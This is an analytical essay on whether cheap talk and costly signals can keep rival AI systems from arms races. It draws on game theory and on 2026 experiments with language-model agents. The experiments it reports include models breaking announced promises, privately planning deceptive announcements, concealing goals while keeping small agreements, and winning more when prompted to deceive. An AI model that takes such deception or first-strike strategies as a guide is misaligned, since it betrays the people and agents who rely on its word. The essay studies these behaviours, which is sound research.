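Baliga and Sjöström then let each side announce "dove" or "hawk" before it decides whether to arm. They prove that the obvious arrangement, in which aggressive types say "hawk" and everyone else says "dove", always ends in an arms race. A listener who heard "hawk" would arm, so the aggressive types would rather say "dove".

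Talk can work if the most aggressive types hide among the peaceful ones and the types in between identify themselves. In the example, the three groups behave as follows:

| Type | Share | Says | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 0.36) | 7% | "Dove" | Arms |
| Fairly tough (cost from 0.36 to 0.93) | 11% | "Hawk" | Holds back if the other side also says "hawk", otherwise arms |
| Normal (cost above 0.93) | 81% | "Dove" | Holds back if the other side also says "dove", otherwise arms |

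Both types do better by saying "dove", but for different reasons. A type that always arms wants an unarmed opponent, and it has an 81% chance of getting one if it says "dove" but only 11% if it says "hawk". A normal type with a cost of 3 expects to lose about 1.1 if it says "dove", including the risk of meeting a very tough opponent. It expects to lose about 2.7 if it says "hawk", because it will then usually end up in an arms race.

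The fairly tough type cares most about avoiding a mismatch. With a cost of 0.6, it expects to lose 0.53 if it says "hawk", 0.56 if it says "dove" and then arms, and 0.78 if it says "dove" and trusts other doves. Saying "hawk" usually provokes the other side into arming, but this type then always knows what the other side will do and can match it. The equilibrium gets around Aumann's objection because some types, though they still want the other side to hold back, will accept a lower chance of that in return for certainty about what it will do.

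Hearing "dove" slightly raises the chance that the speaker is very tough, from 7.2% to 8.1%, because the fairly tough types have dropped out. But their absence also reassures the listener, because the contagion spread through them from the most aggressive types to the peaceful ones. Without them, a normal type can expect 92% of doves to hold back.

How much peace this produces depends on how rare the committed aggressors are. Without talk, both sides would arm every time. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the example gives these rounded figures with talk:

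| Types that always arm | Neither side arms | Both arm | Only one arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The paper proves that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as committed aggressors become rarer. In this example, the pattern no longer holds if more than about 3.7% of types always arm. In a worse equilibrium with the same kinds of message, the two sides stay unarmed only about half the time, even when aggressors are extremely rare.

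The arrangement's drawback is in the last column of the table. Baliga and Sjöström show that any cheap talk that sometimes avoids an arms race must also sometimes let committed aggressors arm against an unsuspecting opponent. They compare this with the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's and used the delay to arm. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the types in the model but do not test it.

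### Do rival AI systems meet the conditions?

The result holds only if committed aggressors are rare, everyone else is in a stag hunt, and striking first brings little advantage. Baliga and Sjöström had states in mind, so whether AI systems meet these conditions is a matter of judgement.

No one knows what share of advanced AI systems would arm regardless of what their rivals did. The 1% rogue share that A. Nobody imagined would be low enough in the example above, but the 10% hostile share in Ou's simulations would be too high. Copying complicates the count, because one hostile model could run as thousands of agents and make up much of what a rival meets, even if few models are hostile.

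The model also assumes that the two sides' types are independent, which may be wrong for systems trained on similar data with similar methods. Each system could then treat its own aims, whether peaceful or hostile, as evidence that its rival's are the same, and the equations above would no longer apply.

Whether the systems are in a stag hunt depends on how the cost of arming compares with the gain from being the only one armed. Software could make a stag hunt less likely, because a system that has written one attack tool can copy it at almost no cost. If arming cost a tenth as much in the example and nothing else changed, the share of types that always arm would rise from 1% to 10%, while the highest share at which talk could still work in this way would fall from 3.7% to about 0.3%. A larger prize, such as the rival's computers, would also increase the share of types that always arm. If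 most types gained by arming against an unarmed rival, the game would be close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which Baliga and Sjöström say that talk is useless.

The model's results do not apply to the outbreak of war if the sides see a large advantage in moving first. The model therefore fits a slow build-up between AI systems better than a sudden strike. Talk could plausibly help two systems that are deciding whether to develop attack tools or hoard computing power, but it probably could not help two systems that could each destroy the other in one attack.

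Cheap talk does not prevent false alarms either. If a rival might attack by mistake because its intrusion detector is faulty, even a sincere promise of peace from that rival does not make the detector more reliable.

Even if all the conditions hold, misunderstandings of the kind discussed in the last section would still be harmful. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, both sides know how common each type is, and both arm after any message other than the two expected ones. A long, carefully qualified statement could therefore set off an arms race.

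### When a third party speaks

Additional participants can help two parties communicate, as discussed in the last section, but they can also do harm. Baliga and Sjöström show this in a later paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by adding a third party that can only make a public statement. Everyone knows that this third party wants side A to act aggressively and side B to hold back. The third party knows A's type, but B does not.

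The provocateur speaks up only when A is a waverer, which would hold back if left alone but would arm if it expected B to. B hears the provocation and almost certainly arms. A already knows its own type, but it can predict B's reaction, so it arms too. If the provocateur stays silent, B infers that A isn't a waverer. Waverers would have held back, so ruling them out makes B think A is more likely to arm. The chance of conflict therefore rises whether or not the provocateur speaks.

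All types on both sides, including A's most aggressive ones, would be better off without the provocateur. The two sides can't agree to ignore it, because neither trusts the other to do so. In this kind of game, where each side's aggression makes the other more aggressive, only a provocateur can influence them, so a peace activist can't use the same method to calm them.

The real provocations that the paper describes are mostly acts, although in its model words are enough to provoke. In December 2001, for instance, militants attacked the Indian parliament, India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops to the Indian border. A provocateur among AI systems would need inside knowledge of one of them, which a developer's employee or another copy of that system might have. A private channel between the two rivals would not protect them, since the provocation works because both hear it.

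### Why a threat can be more believable than a promise

In the arms race model, a side that says "hawk" is telling the truth, and the other side's reaction harms it. Trager finds a similar effect in diplomacy. In 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was costless to send and put no public reputation at risk, but it could have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk, so Russia had reason to believe the warning.

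In Trager's model, one state either threatens another or says nothing. The target decides whether to go ahead with the disputed action and whether to prepare for war. Either side may then attack. A threat may persuade the target to back down, but it may also lead the target to prepare and attack, so a state that isn't willing to fight may not risk making one.

In the main numerical example, the target initially believes there is a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. A threat raises that to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. The target backs down 66% of the time after a threat and never after silence. With slightly different costs of war, allowing threats reduces the chance of war from 14% to 4%. If preparing for war did the target no good, threats would carry no information, because even a state unwilling to fight could make them safely.

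Silence is less reassuring when the target is likely to resist. The most determined states may then say nothing so they can attack an unprepared target. With one set of costs, silence lowers the target's estimate only from 14% to 13%. Some wars in the model happen because a state keeps quiet when a threat would have made the target give way.

An AI system that received a threat might move copies of itself elsewhere, repair weaknesses or alert its developer. These responses would hurt a bluffing sender, so the threat could be believable. But the systems with the most to gain from surprise would send no threat, so silence would be poor evidence of peaceful intentions. A promise of peace is harder to believe than a threat, because a hostile sender would welcome the reaction it invites.

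### What people do when they can talk

Laboratory experiments with people offer some support to both sides of the dispute over Aumann's objection. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested a version of Aumann's game in which only one player could send a message. Messages were effective at producing the best outcome for both players when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, but less effective when the sender chose the action first. The payoffs were the same in either order, which suggests that making a promise affects how people then choose.

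Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that players who could not communicate settled on the worse equilibrium, and that messages moved them towards the better one. But, as Aumann had argued, agreements were fragile when players cared which action the other side took.

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the arms race model itself at the University of Birmingham. Each of 160 participants played once, for money, against an anonymous opponent, with the choice labelled neutrally as X or Y. A computer gave each player an "aggressive", "fairly aggressive" or "normal" type, with chances of 10%, 40% and 50%. Khan switched the contagion on or off by setting the normal type's cost of arming at 8 or 9. In half of the sessions, players could exchange free-form messages before choosing. The number who armed was:

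| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion should stop | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Contagion should reach everyone | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Messages cut the share of players who armed from more than half to 7.5%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. That is about the lowest share the theory allows. One player in ten was assigned a type that gains by arming whatever the other does, so about four in each group of 40 should have armed even if everyone else held back.

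The players probably did not reach this result in the way the model describes. If the 40% who were fairly aggressive had called themselves hawks, about half of the pairs would have contained one hawk and one dove, and the model predicts that both players in those pairs would arm. The low rates of arming fit better with players who promised restraint and kept their word, as Farrell and Rabin expected. This makes the result harder to apply to AI systems, because the restraint may depend on a human reluctance to break promises, and because average earnings of about £7 gave players little reason to fear betrayal.

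The contagion had no clear effect, as the difference between 22 and 26 was not statistically significant. Khan suggests that players did not reason about each other's beliefs through as many steps as the theory requires. AI systems that could do so might be more vulnerable to the spiral than people are.

In separate experiments, Khan tested whether a third party could provoke conflict by recommending a choice. More players chose the aggressive option in some versions with recommendations, but none of the increases was statistically significant. One possible explanation Khan gives is that players ignored the recommendations, which would be a babbling equilibrium that favoured peace.

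## What do language model agents do when they can talk before they act?

In Khan's experiment, more than nine in ten people held back once they could exchange messages. Six studies from 2026 put language models in comparable games, and on average the models also became more peaceful when they could talk. But part of the effect appeared before any agent had read a message, and part appeared in a game where promises should make no difference. The models often didn't do what they had announced, and models from different developers seem to have relied on announcements to different degrees.

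### A message channel in a security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents running on the same model choose each period whether to attack or do nothing. The first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst, without numbers: attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. In a single period this is a prisoner's dilemma, but over many periods restraint can be the best reply to restraint. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents did not know this.

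Chupilkin used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games. One set of rules added a public message log for cheap talk.

| Outcome of 80 games | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| War | 52 (65%) | 34 (42.5%) |
| – both sides attacked | 27 | 7 |
| – only one side attacked | 25 | 27 |
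| – war began in period 1 | 51 | 33 |
| – war began later | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all of the reduction came from two models. Adding the log took Gemini from 18 wars in 20 games to 10, and GPT-5 Mini from 15 to 6. GPT-5 fought in 19 games without the log and 18 with it, and Sonnet did not fight in any of its 40 games.

One-sided attacks did not become rarer, which the totals don't show. The share of agents that attacked fell by about half, from 49% to 26%, and if each side is half as likely to attack, mutual attacks will be about a quarter as common. This is a simpler explanation for the drop in mutual first strikes than the one Chupilkin infers, that communication is especially effective against them. An agent that held back was not much safer with the log, since its risk of being attacked fell only from 31% to 23%.

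The timing of the wars raises a bigger problem. By Chupilkin's description, agents could read each other's messages only "in subsequent periods", so they had nothing to read in period 1. Yet the whole difference between the two versions arose in that period, when war ended 51 games without the log and 33 with it. The agents still playing when messages became readable were already at peace, and only one game in each version later ended in war.

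Chupilkin credits signalling and reciprocity. The agents' private notes do mention trust and signalling more often when there is a log, in 14% of entries against 5%. But an agent cannot reciprocate a message that it has not received, so something else must explain the first period. There are at least three candidates:

- *Expecting to talk later.* An agent may think that messages will help to keep the peace, which makes it more worthwhile to risk restraint at the start. This would be a real benefit of having a channel, but it would not show that anyone believed a message.
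- *The wording of the instructions.* Instructions that mention communication may make a game sound more cooperative. The paper's annex prints only the instructions for the version without communication, so readers cannot compare the two.
- *Writing a message.* A model that has just written something friendly may go on to act accordingly. This is less likely, because agents filled in a message field in every version, even when nobody else would see it. The printed instructions also list the action before the message.

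Another version of the experiment could help separate these explanations by telling agents about a log that then never delivers any messages. If wars still fell by the same amount, the content of the messages could not be the cause.

The delay may also explain why some messages were so frank. Almost half of GPT-5's messages argued for attack or announced one. Such a warning doesn't hurt the attacker if the game ends before the victim can read it. Another 29% of GPT-5's messages proposed rules, such as one that neither side would attack without first posting "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Nothing enforced this rule, and an agent that intended to attack would have done better to ignore it.

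The other two sets of rules made war more likely. With three agents instead of two, 81% of games ended in war. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games did, including all 20 of Sonnet's. Gemini reasoned backwards that there was no reason to hold back in the last period, therefore none in the one before, and so on to the first. Chupilkin did not add messages to either of these versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether talk helps agents who know when the game will end.

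### Messages that both sides read before acting

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of agents exchanged one-sentence messages before choosing their actions in each of ten rounds. The study covers 19,200 pairings but only small models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The pairs played four games, which the instructions described in six ways, for example as a business matter or as international relations.

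The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 became significantly steadier and five became significantly less steady. All five used descriptions of social or team situations.

An agent that attacks in every round is also perfectly steady, so this measure says nothing about peace. But cooperation rose as well:

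| Game | Cooperative choices, without and with messages | Rounds in which both cooperated, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% → 82% | 42% → 72% |
| Snowdrift (each side prefers to do the opposite of the other) | 62% → 84% | 48% → 75% |
| Stag hunt | 71% → 89% | 56% → 83% |
| Harmony (cooperating is best whatever the other does) | 70% → 90% | 58% → 83% |

The last row casts doubt on whether promises caused the rise in cooperation. In Harmony, an agent's best choice does not depend on what the other side does, so it does not need a promise from the other side. Yet messages raised cooperation there by about as much as in the stag hunt.

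Much of the increase came about because most Qwen and Granite agents switched actions every round when they played without messages. Across all four games, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents did this, and the lowest rate in any one game was 66%, for Granite in the stag hunt. An agent that alternates cooperates half the time, so anything that makes it cooperate consistently produces a large gain. With messages, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 44% to 91% for Qwen and from 48% to 76% for Granite, while Falcon and Gemma gained about ten percentage points each. In the stag hunt, Falcon and Gemma already cooperated about nine times in ten, and messages made no measurable difference.

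Lorè and colleagues then tested what the text itself contributed. They took decisions from games with messages and asked the models to make them again, changing only the latest message. The figures show how much each text lowered the chance of switching, in percentage points, compared with no text at all:

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
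| The agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated sentences | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated sentences, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, the partner's real message worked no better than Qwen's own words under the partner's name. For Falcon, remarks such as "The sky is blue" worked as well as a message about the game. Messages made Granite much steadier over whole games, but its partner's latest message had no measurable effect by itself. The accumulated exchange, or the act of writing, may have mattered more. The apparent speaker still affected the models, because irrelevant remarks made all four less steady when they appeared to come from the partner.

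They also responded to messages differently depending on what the partner had just done. Each model received one of two standard messages, one promising to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome and one promising to put the sender's own score first. The selfish message made Gemma less steady than the friendly one did if the partner had just cooperated, but the reverse was true if the partner had just defected. Granite and Qwen showed the same reversal. So even small models do not take a message entirely at face value, although the test measured steadiness and not belief.

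### Do models keep their promises?

Whether a message is worth believing depends on how often senders do what they announce. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six classic games. On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers supplied these announcements, going through every possible combination and telling the model which announcement was supposedly its own. The other players existed only as a line of text listing their announcements.

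The study assigned some promises that nobody should keep. In one game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose the other two have announced three fish each, and the model learns that it has announced five. If it keeps its word, everyone gets nothing. If it catches three instead, the lake survives and everyone gets three, but the study counts this as a broken promise.

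Shi and colleagues do separate such cases from selfish ones. Models broke their word 73% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. The second figure is more relevant to rivals, but the models were instructed to maximise their payout, with no penalty for breaking a promise.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken. They conclude that the models typically pursue payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceive. The design may have contributed to the low awareness, since a model has less reason to mention a promise it never made.

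In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, the agents each wrote a private plan, announced their intended actions one after another, and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick.

How often the agents did what they had announced depended heavily on the game. In one game, each player's reward rises with the lowest effort anyone makes and falls with the player's own effort. This is a stag hunt with several levels of effort, since working hard is worthwhile only if everyone else does too. When all the players were the same model, Claude never broke an announcement, and GPT-5.2 did so 15% of the time.

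In another game, a prisoner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8, and the others get 1.8 each. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in this game. The contrast fits the last section's theory that a promise is more believable when its maker would want to keep it.

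Some broken announcements were harmless. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in the dinner game, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned almost 3 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents, whose announcements were about as unreliable, earned 2.

When agents broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were by agents that had privately planned a different action before making the announcement. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must accept a loss or all suffer. It planned only 4.5% of its breaches there, and most seem to have been reactions to what the other players said.

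The models wrote these plans on request, and Shi and colleagues warn that the plans may not reflect how the models made their choices. The models also had to give their intended action and their planned announcement in answer to two separate questions, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. This could help explain why planning looks so common here when the earlier study found so little awareness.

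Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the dinner game but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, about nine in ten first-round announcements were false, because agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their reported trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale as they learned to believe these announcements, but their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout because they still weren't cooperating.

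### Keeping small promises while hiding the aim

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game closer to bargaining between rivals, based on the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of holding two particular regions, and the first to reach its goal wins. Players see only the territories they control or border. Two players can negotiate in private, with up to eight messages at a time, but nothing enforces their agreements.

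The agents ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Judging by their private reasoning, they sent a deceptive message in 20% of negotiations. They kept 70% of their agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, sent deceptive messages more often than average (in 31% of negotiations) but also kept more of its agreements (78%).

A player can keep all its small promises while hiding the aim they serve. In one game, Yellow allied with Blue while concealing that their goals conflicted. It accepted Blue's support for much of the game and won by betraying Blue at the end. A rival AI system's record of kept agreements may therefore be weak evidence of peaceful intentions, especially if none of those agreements was worth breaking.

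In 82 games, a person took one of the four seats. The 40 students and staff who played kept 65% of their agreements. O'Neill and colleagues say in their abstract that people were significantly less reliable than the models, but the results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the six models combined could easily be due to chance.

An agent won 22% of its games when it could negotiate and 12% when it could not. A prompt to deceive when necessary raised the win rate of a negotiating agent to 33%, though a prompt to bargain harder or seek more support from opponents did almost as well (31%). A developer who wanted its system to win would therefore have some reason to permit deception, and the system's rivals could not see the instruction.

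### How models respond to other agents' promises

Agents can misunderstand each other even when they agree on what the words mean, because one may rely on a promise and another may not. Shi and colleagues found signs of this when they mixed models in the dinner game. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

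According to the researchers, this happens because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, while the other two models treat it as cheap talk. When the majority announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it, and the majority then ordered the expensive one. If the majority always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude.

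This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for everything Llama did. In all-Llama groups, every agent announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. An agent that took those announcements as binding would have had no reason to order the cheap dish. It is therefore unclear what Llama took an announcement to mean, but its interpretation led to losses when its partners did not share it.

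Mixing models caused much smaller gaps in the other games, including the one that resembles a stag hunt. Misplaced trust does the most harm where one side's restraint directly benefits the other, as when diners split a bill. A first strike against a rival that has lowered its guard would have the same structure, with far more at stake.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) examines what models do once a partner has lied. Four agents, each running on a different model, play a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare gets 3, and one that hunts the stag without the full group gets nothing. Before acting, each agent broadcasts a single word. In an earlier experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, a one-word broadcast raised cooperation in this game from 0% to 96.7%.

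El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four with a fixed program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare. This made it impossible for the group to succeed, so the resulting 0% success rate is not evidence about the models. How the other three agents reacted is more informative:

| Share of the other agents hunting the stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
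| No liar in the group | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One agent that always lies | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| One agent that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost all the agents believed the first message, and more than half stopped hunting the stag as soon as they saw the lie. The rest kept hunting it, even though the same agent betrayed them every time. In the original group, Mixtral and DeepSeek gave up for good after the first betrayal in every trial, while Qwen and Llama rarely did. Models that gave up earned 2.42 points per round, and those that kept trying earned 0.45.

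In one trial, Qwen noted after four failed rounds that one player always hunted the hare. It still hunted the stag in the fifth, because the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust". GPT-4o, which took part in later runs, sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 12 of its 27 trials, it hunted the hare in the first round, before anyone had lied to it.

The agent that defected half the time distorted its partners' judgement for longer. About half of them still trusted it at the end, and it earned slightly more than they did (2.64 points per round against 2.37). But members of groups with no liar averaged 8 points, so a player that cared only about its own score would not have chosen this strategy. It makes sense for a player that wants the others to fail, as a hostile rival might.

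Doubt about unseen messages also reduced cooperation. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring, so that each could see only its two neighbours' messages. All four hunted the stag together in 5% of rounds when they were told about this restriction, and in 100% of rounds when they were not.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation fell because agents knew messages were hidden, not because they had less information. But the instructions that disclosed the restriction also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version left out the number of players and removed the unseen players from the record of earlier rounds. Even when agents could see every message, cooperation was 70% under one set of instructions and 100% under the other. Wording alone can therefore change cooperation substantially,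 and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of knowing that messages are hidden.

### What such games can show about capable rivals

The central difficulty between rival AI systems is that neither can observe the other's type, and these games mostly leave it out. In most of them, every player knows what the others stand to gain, so a message can reveal what its sender intends to do but not whether the sender is peaceful. The conquest game has secret goals, but all four players want to win and only one can, so none has a peaceful type to reveal. The scripted liar comes closest to a hostile type, but its message sounds no less cooperative than the other agents' messages. None of the six studies tests an equilibrium like Baliga and Sjöström's, in which some types choose to identify themselves.

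The players also have nothing to lose. A model that scores zero starts the next trial with no memory of the last one, whereas a system that misjudged a real rival might not survive. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them too trusting, but the experimenters then tell many of them to maximise their score, which could make them too ruthless.

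Many of the games are textbook examples that were probably in the models' training data. When Gemini works backwards from the tenth period and attacks in the first, it may be repeating a well-known argument, and it might not apply it to a real conflict in which nobody had written down the payoffs.

More capable systems could be better at both lying and detecting lies, which could change these results. A program that only repeated the word "stag" kept getting some of its partners to cooperate for five rounds. A more capable liar could vary its story, behave well when little was at stake, and choose when to defect. A more capable receiver might notice more, but it would also face better lies. Many of the models in these studies were small or no longer new, so the results are weak evidence of whether liars or receivers would gain more from greater capability.

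The percentages are therefore a poor guide to real rivals, but some of the failures are informative. One pair of widely used models is enough to show that agents can share a language and still disagree about what a promise is worth. A drop in attacks after a channel opens also does not prove that anyone believed the messages, because wars in Chupilkin's experiment became rarer before the agents could read any.

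The choice of model often mattered more than the chance to talk. In Chupilkin's game without messages, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none, a far larger difference than the log made for any model. An opponent would have learned more from knowing which model it faced than from reading that model's promises. But it would also need to know that nobody had retrained the model or given it new instructions, and a message cannot establish that. Even then, the opponent could not always count on peace, since Sonnet attacked in all 20 games when it knew how long they would last.

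## What makes a costly signal of peaceful intent believable?

A hostile system loses nothing by promising peace, but some acts would make it lose a great deal. If a peaceful system can bear the loss from such an act and a hostile one can't, the act provides a kind of evidence of peaceful intent that cheap talk can't.

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out when a costly signal is believable, using the example of an employer that can't tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Poor workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Education adds nothing to a worker's output in this example, but good workers find it easier, so an amount *y* costs a poor worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2.

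Suppose the employer asks for 1.5 units of education. A good worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. A poor worker would end up with only 0.5, so they don't get it. Since only good workers get the education, the employer's belief that education is a sign of a good worker is confirmed. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would work. Poor workers would also meet a requirement below 1, and even good workers wouldn't meet one above 2.

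Such a signal can leave everyone worse off. If three-quarters of the applicants were good and none could signal, the employer would pay them all the average of 1.75. But once employers treat education as the signal, good workers have to get it, because anyone without it would earn only 1. Similarly, if peaceful AI systems usually made some sacrifice, one that declined to would look hostile, whatever its reasons.

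### The separating condition

In Spence's example, both kinds of worker gain the same amount from passing as a good one. Rivals who fear an attack have a harder problem, because a hostile system may gain more from trust than a peaceful one. Let *V*<sub>P</sub> and *V*<sub>H</sub> be what trust is worth to a peaceful and a hostile system, and *C*<sub>P</sub> and *C*<sub>H</sub> what the signal costs them. The signal separates the two types when

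*C*<sub>P</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>P</sub> and *C*<sub>H</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>H</sub>.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a peaceful system, which can then trade and spend less on defence, and 50 to a hostile one, which can then attack a rival that has reduced its defences.

| Signal | Cost to a peaceful system | Cost to a hostile system | Would a peaceful system send it? | Would a hostile system send it? |
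|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy resources worth 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Destroy resources worth 30 | 30 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Destroy resources worth 60 | 60 | 60 | No | No |
| Give up the means of attack | 4 | 60 | Yes | No |

Destroying resources that both types value equally cannot distinguish them, because the amount would have to be at most 10 for a peaceful system to be willing and at least 50 to deter a hostile one. Destroying 30 would even suggest hostility, since only a hostile system could gain by it. With these values of trust, the loss from sending a signal has to be at least five times as large for a hostile system as for a peaceful one.

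Giving up the means of attack can meet that requirement. The peaceful system loses a little, perhaps because the same tools helped to deter others, while the hostile one loses its ability to attack. The example assumes that an attack is worth 70 to the hostile system if the rival is off guard and 20 if the rival is alert, so trust is worth 50 to it. If it disarmed, it would have only the ordinary benefits of trust, which are worth 10 to either system. That is 60 less than it would get from a surprise attack. It does better to keep its weapons and get 20, and its refusal to disarm reveals that it is hostile.

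If an attack on an alert rival were worth only 5, the hostile system would disarm too and get the 10. The rival would then be safe, but it would not learn whether the system was hostile. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) separates these two effects. An act can convey that the actor does not want to attack, or it can change the actor's options so that attacking is no longer worthwhile or no longer possible. The paper is about how the United States could reassure states that fear its AI programme, but the distinction also applies to AI systems.

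### Sunk costs and tied hands

Most theory on costly signals between states builds on a distinction in Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it doesn't do what it said, such as by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning.

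Fearon was writing about threats, but the distinction is just as important for promises of peace. The destroyed resources in the table are sunk costs, and they fail as signals because they hurt both types equally. A penalty for attacking hurts only a system that attacks. Suppose a system deposits 50 with a neutral party, which keeps the money if the system attacks. A peaceful system expects to get its deposit back, while a hostile one expects to lose as much as it would gain from being trusted.

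Cyberattacks are hard to trace, so the neutral party will sometimes make mistakes. Let *d* be the chance that it keeps the deposit after an attack, and *f* the chance that it wrongly keeps the deposit when there was none. A deposit of size *B* must satisfy *fB* ≤ 10 and *dB* ≥ 50, which is possible only if *d* is at least five times *f*. If investigators trace nine attacks in ten and blame an innocent system one time in ten, any deposit from about 56 to 100 works. If they trace only four in ten and blame innocent systems at the same rate, no deposit works.

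In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A promise of restraint carries a different risk, since a system that has ensured it would suffer heavily for attacking may also hesitate to hit back.

Fearon acknowledged the puzzle of why real leaders sometimes bluff. One possible answer is that real signals rarely have only one effect. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops both sinks costs and improves the chance of winning, and that bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects.

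Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observes that Fearon's two types differ in two respects, when the cost falls due and whether it depends on what the sender does later. That leaves room for two more types. Applied to a promise not to attack, the four look like this:

| | The cost is the same whatever the sender does | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
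| The sender pays now | Sunk cost: it destroys some of its chips | Reducible cost: it pays a deposit and gets it back after a year of peace |
| The sender pays later | Instalment cost: it will pay for inspections every month | Tied hands: it will owe a fine if it attacks |

Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over territory and rate how likely it was to carry out the threat. On a scale from 0 to 10, a signal with a cost of 10 made the threat more believable for all four types of signal. A cost of 2 did so only if the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. The study tested threats and human judges, so it is only weak evidence about peaceful signals between AI systems. But it suggests that when a sender can't make a large gesture, a deposit it recovers by keeping its word may be more believable than other small signals.

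### How large a first gesture must be

A peaceful system may find even a well-designed gesture too risky if it expects the other side to take advantage. This problem is central to the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. He applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

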